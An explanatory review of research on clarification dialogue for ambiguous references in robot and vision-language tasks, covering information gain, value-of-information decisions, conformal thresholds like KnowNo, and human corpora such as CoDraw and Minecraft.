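# Clarification Dialogue for Ambiguous References in Visual and Embodied Tasks

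## What referent ambiguity is and how a clarification exchange works

Clarification dialogue is conversation that settles what someone meant before anyone acts on it. In visual and embodied tasks, a program that receives images or a robot with a camera asks the questions, usually to find out which object a person is talking about. The object, place or action the speaker has in mind is the *referent*. *Referent ambiguity* occurs when a request fits two or more candidates and does not show which one the speaker means.

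Requests often leave out necessary information. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed videos of indoor scenes to 50 people without special training and had them write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked something the robot would need to answer. That figure covers several kinds of missing information, so the share with an ambiguous referent is smaller.

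### Bringing the cup

Suppose a person in a kitchen tells a robot, "Bring the cup." Four cups are on the counter: one red, one blue, and two white, one of which has a cat painted on it.

The robot starts by listing what "the cup" could refer to. This requires *grounding*, which means linking words to the things they refer to in a scene. Recent systems often do this with a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The result is a *candidate set*, the objects or actions that fit everything said and seen so far. Here, the set contains all four cups but not the kettle.

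The next step is the *ask-or-act decision*, the choice at each turn between asking another question and committing to a referent. If there is one cup on the counter, the robot should fetch it, and asking a question would be *over-asking*. If there are four, fetching one without asking is *under-asking*. It is also an example of *single-pass prediction*, which means choosing the referent from the request and the scene alone. If nothing favours any of the four cups, the robot has a one in four chance of choosing the right one.

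So the robot asks a *clarification question* to find out what the speaker meant before it commits to a cup. Asking about the material is useless if all the cups are ceramic. "Is it the red one?" identifies the cup only if the answer is yes. "What colour is it?" is better because every possible answer rules out at least two cups. The usual measure of a question's value is *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty over the candidate set once someone answers, measured in bits. Four equally likely cups amount to two bits of uncertainty, and the colour question removes 1.5 of them on average.

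The person says "white". The robot has to work out that this rules out the red and blue cups, then decide again whether to ask or act, now with two candidates. If the white cups differ in size as well as in the pictures on them, asking about either attribute would give the same information gain. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, had 1,200 crowdworkers look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. For cups, colour ranked first, pictures on the surface second and size last. Their system picks the attribute with the highest information gain and uses the ranking to break ties, so the robot asks, "The one with the cat or the plain one?" The person chooses the plain one, which leaves a single candidate, and the robot fetches it.

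On photographs from a university campus, one question of this sort led to the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when a VLM wrote the question freely and 73.7% when the VLM had to pick a single attribute by itself. Controlling the question evidently helps, but it is unclear how much the ranking contributes, because no version of the system used information gain without the ranking. Terashima and colleagues also kept only scenes in which one well-chosen question was enough.

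The exchange works the same way when something other than an object is unclear. "Put the cup away" may mean putting it in the cupboard or in the dishwasher. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that checks each instruction for an unclear action or location and offers the user a short list of interpretations that fit its skills and the rooms of the house. A request can also contain two ambiguities. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asks the robot to fetch the vase that Anna gave her and take it to "my bedroom", and the robot has to ask both whether it has the right vase and which of four bedrooms is hers.

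### Problems that look similar

"Bring the cup" can also fail for reasons other than referent ambiguity, and the remedies differ. If the kitchen has no cup, the referent is missing, and asking about colour won't help because the candidate set is empty. "Empty the cup" rests on a false premise if the cup is already empty. "Bring my favourite cup" depends on an unstated preference, so the words single out one cup, but by a property that a camera can't detect. If the speaker asks for the cup with her name on it and the name faces the wall, the evidence exists but is hidden from the camera. In this case, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, have the robot move its camera before asking a question.

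These categories overlap, and benchmarks can label similar cases differently. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) classify a request for a rubber duck as "missing referent" when the scene contains no duck. Wu and colleagues classify a question about the teddy bear on the bed as "false presupposition" when there is no teddy bear there. Figures for false premises from these two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

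It is important to distinguish these categories because models behave very differently on them. Yeke and colleagues had six VLMs plan a robot's actions and measured how often they asked a question or admitted uncertainty when an instruction gave them reason to. The models did so on 41.3% of the instructions with a missing referent but only 2.6% of those with an ambiguous one. Only 420 of the 6,069 instructions had an ambiguous referent, so a model's overall score on this benchmark is almost no help in predicting how it would handle one.

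### Alternatives to asking

Asking a question is only one way an agent can respond to an ambiguous request. In *RACQUET*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) describe two friends at a busy crossing, one of whom asks, "Where's the bus headed?" while several buses are in sight. The other can ask which bus he means, infer from what she knows about him that he means the vintage one, list every destination, or glance at one bus and give its destination. When Testoni and colleagues asked four people such questions about photographs, 91% of the 100 replies openly acknowledged the ambiguity, half of them by asking and half by listing. The vision-language models acknowledged it far less often, and when they did, they listed the possible answers.

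Listing the possible referents works better for answering questions than for fetching objects. An agent can name the colours of three buses in one sentence, but a person who asks it to fetch the cup usually wants only one. Listing also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) had a person check three VLMs' replies to ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, between 9 and 16 of 50 replies correctly listed several referents but misdescribed something in the image.

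Guessing is sensible when only one candidate is prominent. Jang and Kim (2026) turn this into a rule in *AQUA*. They score each object in a photograph by its size and its closeness to the centre, with size making up 70% of the score, and treat anything above a threshold as prominent. The agent should assume the speaker means the prominent object if there is only one, respond with a list if there are two or three, and ask a question if there are five or more. Human judges agreed with the rule on 48 of 50 examples with one prominent object, but on only 32 of 50 where it called for a list and 32 of 50 where it called for a question. There seems to be no sharp line at which a question becomes the right response, and a benchmark that marks either a list or a question as an error is partly based on a convention.

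### Noticing, choosing and using

A robot that brings the wrong cup may have failed to notice that there were several, asked a question that did not distinguish between them, or misapplied a good answer. These failures involve separate abilities, but studies often report a single score that combines them.

Wu and colleagues regard noticing ambiguity as the prerequisite for clarification, and their benchmark tests only that step. The agent answers or declines, and nobody replies. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, turned shopping dialogues into text-only episodes in which a program gets a list of candidate objects and may ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position before naming one. When the request is clear, the list has a single entry, so the program can detect ambiguity by counting the entries. The episodes therefore test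 which questions it chooses and when it stops asking. Terashima and colleagues also take the ambiguity as given, but after the person replies, a VLM has to use the reply to mark the right region of the image. Their success figures measure choosing the question and using the answer together.

### When a question is useful

A *useful question* is one whose answer improves the agent's later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Studies mostly measure this by whether the agent asks only when it needs to, whether the answer shrinks the candidate set, how few questions the agent asks, and whether the *success rate* rises, meaning the share of episodes in which the agent ends with the right referent or completes the task. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

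A model should ask for clarification only when needed. Riedler and colleagues combined an instruction to ask or list the possibilities with a direct adjustment of the models' internal activations. Their three VLMs then asked or listed on 86.4% of ambiguous inputs but also on 66.3% of clear ones, so a test using only ambiguous inputs would have made the method look much more successful than it was.

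Counting questions can also mislead because a model may ask questions that don't help identify the object. Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave an ordinary language model their shopping episodes without telling it that its job was to identify an object. It asked something in 51.9% of the clear episodes and nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones, and most of its questions were offers to put an item in the cart or to help with something else. It ended with the right object 78.2% of the time. Because over two-thirds of the episodes were clear, a program that never asked anything managed 79.2%.

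An agent can ask the right number of questions and still choose the wrong object. Khebour and Krishnaswamy took a model that had gone through *supervised fine-tuning* (training to imitate example outputs) and added a small component that decides when to ask, which they trained by *reinforcement learning* (training from rewards for the outcomes of the system's own behaviour). In the 48 episodes that called for three questions, this agent stopped on time in 83.3%, but it stopped on time with the right object in only 56.2%. In 15 of these episodes, three questions are not enough to single out the referent, which probably explains much of the gap.

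Task success and dialogue quality can also improve separately in visual guessing games. In these games, a *questioner* asks questions to identify an object, and an *answerer*, a person or program that knows which object it is, replies (some papers say "oracle" or "simulated user"). *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* (2018) compares several versions of a questioner that chooses its questions by information gain. One version fitted its internal model of the answerer to that answerer's own replies, which raised the game score considerably but barely improved the dialogue. Another version had better dialogue because it drew on a set of questions that overlapped less, but its score hardly changed. *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021) accordingly scores the two separately, using correct guesses for task success and measures such as how much the questions in a dialogue repeat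 each other for dialogue quality.

### Where the idea comes from

The view that speaker and listener establish a reference together comes from psychology. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued that the speaker presents a description and the listener has to accept it before the conversation moves on. Older accounts had the speaker issue a description and left the listener to decode it. A listener who asks "Which one?" has not yet accepted the description. Carrying on counts as acceptance, so on their account a robot that silently reaches for a cup has in effect claimed to understand.

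They tested the idea on eight pairs of students, who sat on either side of a screen with the same 12 abstract figures. One student described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. The describers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One description, for example, shrank from "a person who's ice skating", with some remarks about the arms, to "the ice skater". The share of placements in which the listener asked for more description fell from 36% to 3%. The figures had no ordinary names, so people would probably need less negotiation to describe four cups. Still, the result suggests that people who have agreed on a description mostly stop needing to ask. Many tests of machines don't let them build on earlier agreement in this way. Yeke and colleagues, for instance, assume no earlier conversation.

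*GuessWhat?!* (2016) brought the exchange into computer vision with a game about photographs in which the questioner asks yes-or-no questions until ready to guess the hidden object. Human players asked an average of 5.2 questions per dialogue and succeeded 95% of the time with three objects in the picture and around 70% of the time with 20. *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017) then used the game, with its more than 150,000 human dialogues, as a task for a trained system. Liu and Yang trace a separate history of robots that ask questions, from INGRESS, which asked about particular objects during manipulation, to robots that choose which attribute to ask about and later ones that decide whether to ask at all.

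### Who answers

How well these results carry over to a real kitchen depends a good deal on who answers the questions. In records of human conversation and in the original guessing games, people both ask and answer. When researchers train a questioner, a program usually answers, and programs are easy to question. For example, the scripted user of Khebour and Krishnaswamy always replies truthfully, with exactly one attribute per question. Most tests of existing VLMs end with the model's first response, so they have no answerer. Experiments in simulated homes tend to use simulated users. Terashima and colleagues had crowdworkers answer while looking at a photograph, and experiments with physical robots can put a person in the room, who may say something the researchers didn't plan for.

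*OntoPlan* compares how a robot handled the same ten ambiguous instructions when its questions received a fixed automatic reply and when a user answered them. One instruction was to put the coffee cups back where they originally were, now that the guests had left. With the automatic reply, the robot did not reach the goal. When it asked the user where the cups had been, the user said "Kitchen on Floor_B", and the cups ended up there.

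## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

Decision theory compares asking with acting by measuring the benefit of a right choice, the harm of a wrong one and the burden of a question on the same scale.

### Asking as a decision

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied this idea to spoken dialogue. One of their prototypes, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled front-desk requests at Microsoft. It estimated the probability of each possible goal and chose the response with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. When a visitor asked it to contact Fred Smith, the speech recogniser garbled the end of the sentence, but a visit was still by far the most likely goal, so the system offered to call Smith. Another request came through so badly that the most likely goal had a probability of only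 about one half, so the system asked the visitor to repeat it.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a cup. Let p(c) be the probability that candidate c is the referent, and U(x, c) the utility of choosing x when the referent is c. The value of committing now is the expected utility of the best available choice:

V = max over x of Σ p(c) U(x, c)

Here Σ means adding up over all the candidates. For a question q, let P(a | q) be the probability of hearing answer a, V(a) the value of the best choice after that answer, and k the cost of asking. The net value of the question is then

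Net(q) = Σ P(a | q) V(a) − V − k

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The robot asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise commits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule to decide when a language model should ask.

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) rank questions on technical help forums by *expected value of perfect information*. They calculate it as Σ P(a | q) V(a), where V(a) measures how complete the post would be once it included the answer. They don't subtract V, the value without asking. This doesn't change the ranking, because V is the same for every question about a post, but it means the score can't show whether to ask at all. Their study also found that a post often has no single best question. Pairs of experts picked the best of ten questions for each of 500 posts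 and seldom chose the same one (agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement rose to 0.87 when one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other.

### An example with two cups

Suppose a robot gets +1 for choosing the right cup and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use the same rewards in their shopping episodes. If two cups are equally likely to be the right one, guessing scores 0 on average. Asking a question that identifies the right cup scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot should ask.

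If one cup has probability p, choosing it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is less than 0.9, the value of asking, only when p is below 0.95, so a robot that is 96% sure should fetch the cup without asking. The threshold is higher when a mistake does more harm. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the bowls is metal. If a mistake scores −9 instead of −1, the robot should ask until it is 99% sure.

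Mistakes can also be easy to correct. Suppose the robot can go back for the other cup, and the second trip reduces the person's payoff by only 0.15. Guessing between two equally likely cups then has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.925, which is higher than the payoff from asking. With these two cups, guessing is better whenever a correction reduces the payoff by less than twice as much as a question does.

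Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, an agent that makes this comparison. They tested it on ambiguous written questions, with a language model playing the user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. The other methods they ran on the same small model asked more questions.

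### Information gain and usefulness

Many systems, including AQM, the method in *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, choose questions by information gain instead, which requires no utilities. Uncertainty over the candidate set C is its *entropy*:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

IG(q) = H(C) − Σ P(a | q) H(C | a)

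where H(C | a) is the entropy that remains after answer a. Terashima and colleagues use this formula with equal probabilities for all candidates.

The two measures give different results for the four cups in the kitchen (red, blue, plain white, and white with a cat). The last column assumes that any follow-up is a yes-or-no question.

| First question | Information gain (bits) | Value if the robot then guesses | Value if it asks until one cup is left |
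|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.50 | n/a |
| "Is it the red one?" | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.775 |
| "Is it white?" | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| "What colour is it?" | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

If the robot has to guess straight after one question, "Is it white?" and "Is it the red one?" are equally useful, even though the first has a higher information gain. The robot can prepare one guess for each answer, so it will be right for two of the four cups however the question divides them. "Is it white?", which splits the cups evenly, is better only if the robot can ask again. The robot then always needs two questions, while starting with the red cup takes 2.25 on average. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) favours even splits more strongly than information gain alone does, because it divides the gain by a number that grows as the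 split becomes less even. That makes sense in a long game but not before an immediate guess.

The difference can be much larger when some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose the robot is unsure which of two matching spoons a person wants, and a mistake carries a loss of 0.02. There is also a 10% chance that she means the metal bowl, where a mistake carries a loss of 1. Asking about the spoon gains one bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.01. Asking about the bowl gains only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), which is about how programs should allocate their computing time, proves that the option with the highest information gain can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

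Researchers have tried to fix information gain as well as replace it. In *What Should I Ask?*, Shukla, Elmadjian and colleagues (2019) rewarded a questioner in the *GuessWhat?!* game for information gain multiplied by a measure of how uneven the objects' probabilities were after the answer. They did this because an answer can change the probabilities a lot and still leave the likely objects about equally probable. They also gave no reward for repeated questions.

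In experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the main advantage of calculating a question's value directly was asking fewer questions. On the written questions, two entropy-based alternatives came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with one of the models. In a text simulation of household cooking, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

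### Looking more than one question ahead

An exact calculation would consider every possible sequence of questions and answers, which quickly becomes impractical. Paek and Horvitz therefore recommend evaluating only the next question, and mention minimising entropy as one way to approximate its value. REVOIR also uses one-step lookahead.

This shortcut can make a robot commit too early. Suppose one cup has a probability of 0.8 and five others have 0.04 each. Fetching the likeliest cup is worth 0.6. Asking whether it is the right one and then guessing is worth only 0.58, because a "no" still leaves five cups, so a robot that looks one step ahead doesn't ask. If it could keep asking yes-or-no questions until only one cup was left, that plan would be worth about 0.85. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes an agent that evaluates questions by their effects over several turns. This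 is the natural remedy, though it takes more computation.

### When the answer may be wrong

So far every answer has been true. Now suppose the person answers wrongly with probability 0.2. With two equally likely cups, a robot that follows the answer is right 80% of the time, so asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0 for guessing. With an error rate of e, asking is worth 0.9 − 2e, so it is better than guessing only when e is below 0.45.

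The unreliability of answers matters more when the robot already favours one object. If one cup has a probability of 0.85 and the person names the other, the favourite's probability falls to 0.59, and the robot should still fetch it. No answer can change the robot's choice, so the question is worth nothing even before subtracting its cost, although its information gain is about 0.15 bits. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an answer has no positive information value if it leaves the agent's beliefs, its permissions and the value of its later actions unchanged. In the cup example the beliefs do change, but not enough to change which cup the robot should fetch.

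Asking again can help. If two cups are equally likely and errors are independent, asking until two answers agree, which takes at most three questions, is worth 0.56, compared with 0.5 for asking once. In practice, though, a person who has confused the two cups will probably give the same wrong answer again.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The robot also needs a candidate list that contains the referent. Terashima and colleagues guaranteed this by removing an object from both the candidates and the correct answers if the VLM failed to detect it. If a robot's list omits the referent one time in ten and the answer doesn't reveal the omission, the question that was worth 0.9 is worth only 0.7.

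The probabilities must also be *calibrated*, so that candidates given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game in which a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. When each question reduced the score by 0.05, their agent scored 5.01 and the best tuned alternative 3.65. When each question reduced it by 0.20, their agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the agent was probably overestimating what it would learn. Their calibration check supports this explanation, because the models' probabilities were reasonable for animals but less so for diseases.

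Nobody knows exactly how much an interruption burdens the person being asked. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question and call modelling the real mental effort an open research problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalise long messages on the written questions, but the designer still chooses the word limits. The benefit of a question is easier to measure in artificial tasks. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) frames each decision as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute whether a question was worth asking without a human judge.

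### KnowNo and calibrated thresholds

In KnowNo, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, the user chooses an acceptable failure rate, and a statistical technique called *conformal prediction* finds a threshold for asking that meets it. This avoids the need to assign a numerical penalty to questions.

A language model reads a text description of the scene and the request, then proposes four possible actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and records the probability the model gives each one. To set the threshold for keeping an option, the researchers do this for 400 scenes in which they know the right option. For each scene, they calculate a shortfall, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, and they rank the shortfalls from smallest to largest. For a failure rate of 15%, they take the 341st, or one slightly later in the ranking to allow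 for an unlucky sample of scenes. If that shortfall is 0.8, then in a new scene KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

This works because a new scene drawn in the same way as the 400 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its correct option is kept at least 85% of the time. The method works even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the rate of correct plans stayed at about 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of scenes instead of 67%.

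The guarantee applies only to scenes like those used for calibration, so moving the robot to a different kind of kitchen can invalidate it. It's also an average, so a robot could meet it by handling clear requests perfectly and failing on many ambiguous ones. It assumes that the text description is correct, that the robot can carry out its plan, and that the person answers faithfully. In the kitchen trials with the main model, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. If one answer in five were wrong and the robot asked in 67% of scenes, wrong answers alone could cause up to 13% of tasks to fail.

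The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the questions are useful, since a robot that always asked could satisfy it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduced how often the robot needed help by fine-tuning the language model so that fewer options passed the threshold.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic problem. Its dataset has 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several. The paper tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on these tasks with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller Llama models. The simulated robot usually either always asked for clarification or never did. On average, the options the methods kept overlapped by less than 20% with the objects the person could have meant. The GPT models in particular tended to give their first choice such a high probability that the methods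 ruled out every other option. Having the model label its own best option "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate in most cases.

Ivanova and colleagues also reran KnowNo on its original tasks and got results similar to the published ones. They suspect that it had succeeded largely because those tasks were simple and uniform, with one-step instructions and only three or four objects in a scene.

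## Records of people: when they ask and what they ask about

Researchers often treat recordings of people working together as the standard for when an agent should ask. Much of this work uses two collections of typed conversations. In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which has 509 dialogues, an architect sees a target structure and tells a builder how to make it from coloured blocks in a simulated world. The architect can watch the builder work but can't move the blocks. CoDraw, which has 9,993 dialogues, is a drawing game in which a teller describes a clip-art scene and a drawer tries to recreate it. The teller may look at the drawing only once. Nobody told the builders, the drawers or the participants in the household corpus TEACh when to ask.

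### How often people ask

According to a common estimate, clarification makes up about 4% of ordinary conversation and 11% of conversation in which one person follows another's instructions. Ivanova and colleagues use this estimate to explain why ambiguity matters for robots, citing *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024). That paper takes the two figures from separate studies that counted different things.

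The 4% figure comes from *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* by Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001). They examined about 150,000 words of transcribed British speech and found that clarification requests made up just under 4% of the sentences in everyday conversation, and just under 3% when lessons, business meetings and similar settings were included. One person labelled the requests. Questions about a referent were much rarer than 4%, because the count includes remarks like "Pardon?" and about 35% of the requests were about which words someone had said.

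The 11% comes from CoDraw. For *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023), two annotators labelled the drawers' 13,727 distinct messages. They marked a message as a request if the drawer was probably asking for more information about an earlier instruction in order to carry it out. They disagreed on only 3.6% of the messages. The 8,807 requests made up 11.4% of all the drawers' messages, or 5.7% of both players' messages, since the tellers wrote just as many.

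The share of questions in the Minecraft corpus also falls when all messages are counted. In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted 4,904 builder messages into eight types. They found 914 questions about an instruction, such as "What color?", which made up 18.6% of the builders' messages but 5.7% of all messages in the corpus.

Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, compare four other collections, counting everyone's turns.

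| Setting | Share of everyone's turns | Share of the instruction follower's turns |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 3.1% | n/a |
| Booking travel by phone | 4.6% | n/a |
| Building a model plane face to face | 5.8% | n/a |
| Finding and moving objects in a 3D game | 6.8% | n/a |
| CoDraw | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Minecraft | 5.7% | 18.6% |

These studies define clarification and divide up conversations somewhat differently, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, across everyone's turns, clarification requests seem to be about one and a half to two times as common in instruction-following conversations as in ordinary ones, rather than nearly three times. The followers' rate is higher, at 11% to 19% of their messages in CoDraw and Minecraft, because it excludes the instruction giver's messages.

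How often drawers asked also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. In 59% of CoDraw games the drawer made no clarification requests, while in the rest such requests made up 24% of the drawer's messages. The data don't identify the players, so it is unclear whether the drawers who never asked had clearer instructions or were just less inclined to ask.

### What they ask about

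CoDraw players asked most often how objects related to one another, then where things went in the scene, then which pose and expression to give the boy or girl, followed by direction and size. Of these topics, they asked least often which of several objects the teller meant. Madureira and Schlangen suggest this may be partly because experienced tellers know there are several kinds of tree and say which one they want.

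Most of the CoDraw requests were yes-or-no questions. *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021) analyses dialogues from a robot-style task, where people often asked open questions, such as "what" and "where" questions, about the features and locations of objects, the goal and the procedure. The form of the questions evidently depends on how much the person already knows about the task.

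### Ambiguous references in Minecraft

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) tested whether people ask for clarification when a reference is ambiguous. They combined two sets of labels for the Minecraft corpus. One set, covering 100 dialogues, records what phrases refer to and marks those with more than one possible referent. The other records how messages relate to each other, including which question is about which instruction. They used a script to align the two sets word by word and check whether a builder had asked about an ambiguous phrase.

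The 100 dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?". (Madge and colleagues give these as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but out of the 3,343 utterances they report, the shares would be 5.4% and 6.5%.) Of the 40 ambiguous references, 24 point to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the block world. Builders asked about none of the 16. Among the 24, Madge and colleagues found one case close to something a builder later asked about.

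In many of the 40 cases, the architect was expressing approval, as in "that's perfect", or the builder was asking "like this?", and it didn't matter exactly what "that" or "this" referred to. The builder had no reason to ask, since no answer could have changed what the builder did next. Madge and colleagues don't count how many of the 40 could have led a builder to make a mistake.

Builders sometimes guessed what an architect was referring to and then had to correct their work. One architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed which block that meant, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed the mistake and asked, "like that?" Another architect wanted "the same thing on the other side", and the builder's guess led to extensive rebuilding.

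When builders did ask clarification questions, they mostly asked about details the architect had left out. One builder, told to put two orange blocks to the right of another block, asked how to orient them. Builders also asked whether a pattern was about to repeat, which could save the architect several instructions.

Madge and colleagues then gave language models the conversation up to each ambiguous phrase and up to each message that a builder had asked about, with the block positions written as text. There were at most 440 such points. One person judged whether the models' questions addressed the 16 ambiguous references to the block world.

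| Who responded | Questions at all points | Relevant questions about the 16 references |
|---|---|---|
| Human builders | n/a | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

The models were therefore more likely than people to ask about an ambiguous reference, though even the best one asked in fewer than a third of cases. In the "previous one" example, a model asked a question that would have caught the misunderstanding before the builder placed anything. None of the models learned the builders' habit of acting first and then asking "like that?"

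The high totals are harder to interpret because the test included no ordinary clear instructions, so a model that asked about everything would have scored very well. Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more. The results for Llama 2 support this, since only the prompt changed. The comparison between models adds little, because they also differ in size and training. Llama 3.2, which Madge and colleagues class as a reasoning model, asked only two more questions than Llama 2 with the plain prompt.

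### When mistakes are cheap

Builders had good reason to guess, because they could quickly remove a misplaced block and the architect was watching and could point out the mistake. This resembles the case of the two cups where a second trip is easy. Shi and colleagues counted 1,021 questions in which builders checked work they had already done, and 914 about instructions. Drawers in CoDraw could also undo their actions, and they could start with a rough version because they knew the teller could look at the picture once.

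Mistakes mattered more in the 3D game in the table, because players were told they would earn less if they pressed the wrong button or put something in the wrong cabinet. This game had the highest rate of clarification. According to Benotti and Blackburn's table, 53% of the requests were about how to carry out an instruction, compared with 22% in the plane-building task. One player following directions back to a cabinet asked about the way through, then the corner, then the steps.

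Benotti and Blackburn list irreversible actions as one of six likely reasons for the many questions about actions. Their comparison can't separate the effect of irreversible actions from that of the other reasons, which include much longer dialogues and a follower who knows less than the person giving instructions. Requests to clarify what a phrase meant or referred to made up about 2% of turns in this game, compared with 3% in the plane-building task, where the researchers describe no such penalty.

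A household robot can make mistakes that are easy to fix, such as putting a cup on the wrong shelf, and mistakes that may not be, such as microwaving the wrong plate. Ivanova and colleagues put safety in a separate category for this reason, and they are more willing to accept obvious questions about it. The Minecraft builders could undo almost anything they did, so a robot that copied them would be learning from people who rarely faced the second kind of mistake.

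### Predicting when a person will ask

Models trained on the recordings have trouble predicting when people will ask, even where the aim is to copy people. Madureira and Schlangen trained a neural network to predict, at each turn in CoDraw, whether the drawer would make a request. Its average precision was 0.35, while random guessing would score 0.11. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the turns the model rates as most likely to contain a request do contain one. Recognising a request after the drawer had written it was much easier, with a score of 0.99.

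The network also seems to have learned more about which drawers tend to ask questions than about which instructions need clarifying. Removing the drawer's earlier messages from its input hurt its performance almost as much as removing the whole earlier conversation, while removing the teller's earlier messages made almost no difference.

For their 2024 paper, Madureira and Schlangen built a stronger model that was given the available clip-art pieces and also learned from the drawers' actions. Its best score for predicting when to ask was still only 0.42. When they told the model that a request had occurred and had it predict which objects the request was about, the best score was 0.75, so it is evidently easier to learn what a question is about than when to ask it.

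In Minecraft, Shi and colleagues trained a model to choose between building, asking and saying something else. It matched the human builder on 80% of turns, but a model that always built would have matched on 75%. The model chose to ask on 64% of the turns where the human builder asked a clarification question. Their results imply that the builder asked on only about a third of the turns where the model chose to ask.

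One possible explanation is that people don't agree on when to ask. In a pilot study in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024), three people took over as the drawer at 90 points in recorded CoDraw games. The original drawer had asked for clarification at half of these points. One of the three asked at 36% of the 90 points and another at 85%. Corrected for chance, agreement among the three was only 0.18 out of 1, and it fell to 0.06 when the original drawer was included.

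Their average F1 score for predicting when the original drawer asked for clarification was 0.51. F1 combines the share of real requests that someone predicts with the share of their predictions that are right. Madureira and Schlangen note that 0.51 is not much better than the 0.41 models had achieved, but the two scores are not comparable because requests were much more common in the people's test. Half of the points in that test had a request, so tossing a coin would score about 0.50 and always asking would score 0.67. Only about 11% of turns in the models' test had one, so always asking would score 0.20. The people therefore did no better than these simple strategies, although the models did.

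The study is small, and its participants read conversations they hadn't taken part in. The original drawer might have had a reason for asking that doesn't appear in the text. A model trained on the recordings also lacks this information.

### Should a model ask when people do?

Recordings show how often people ask, when they ask and what they ask about, but they are poor evidence of whether asking helped. In CoDraw, the drawing's similarity to the target picture, scored from 0 to 5, rose by an average of 0.59 in rounds where the drawer asked for clarification and 0.53 in other rounds. The drawers chose when to ask, so these rounds may have differed in other ways that affected the scores.

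In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) changed when a drawing program asks for clarification. They first checked whether the program was uncertain at the moments when people had asked, measuring its uncertainty about which piece to draw and about the piece's size, orientation and position. Using these measurements to predict when people asked gave an average precision of 0.19, barely above the 0.14 for random guessing.

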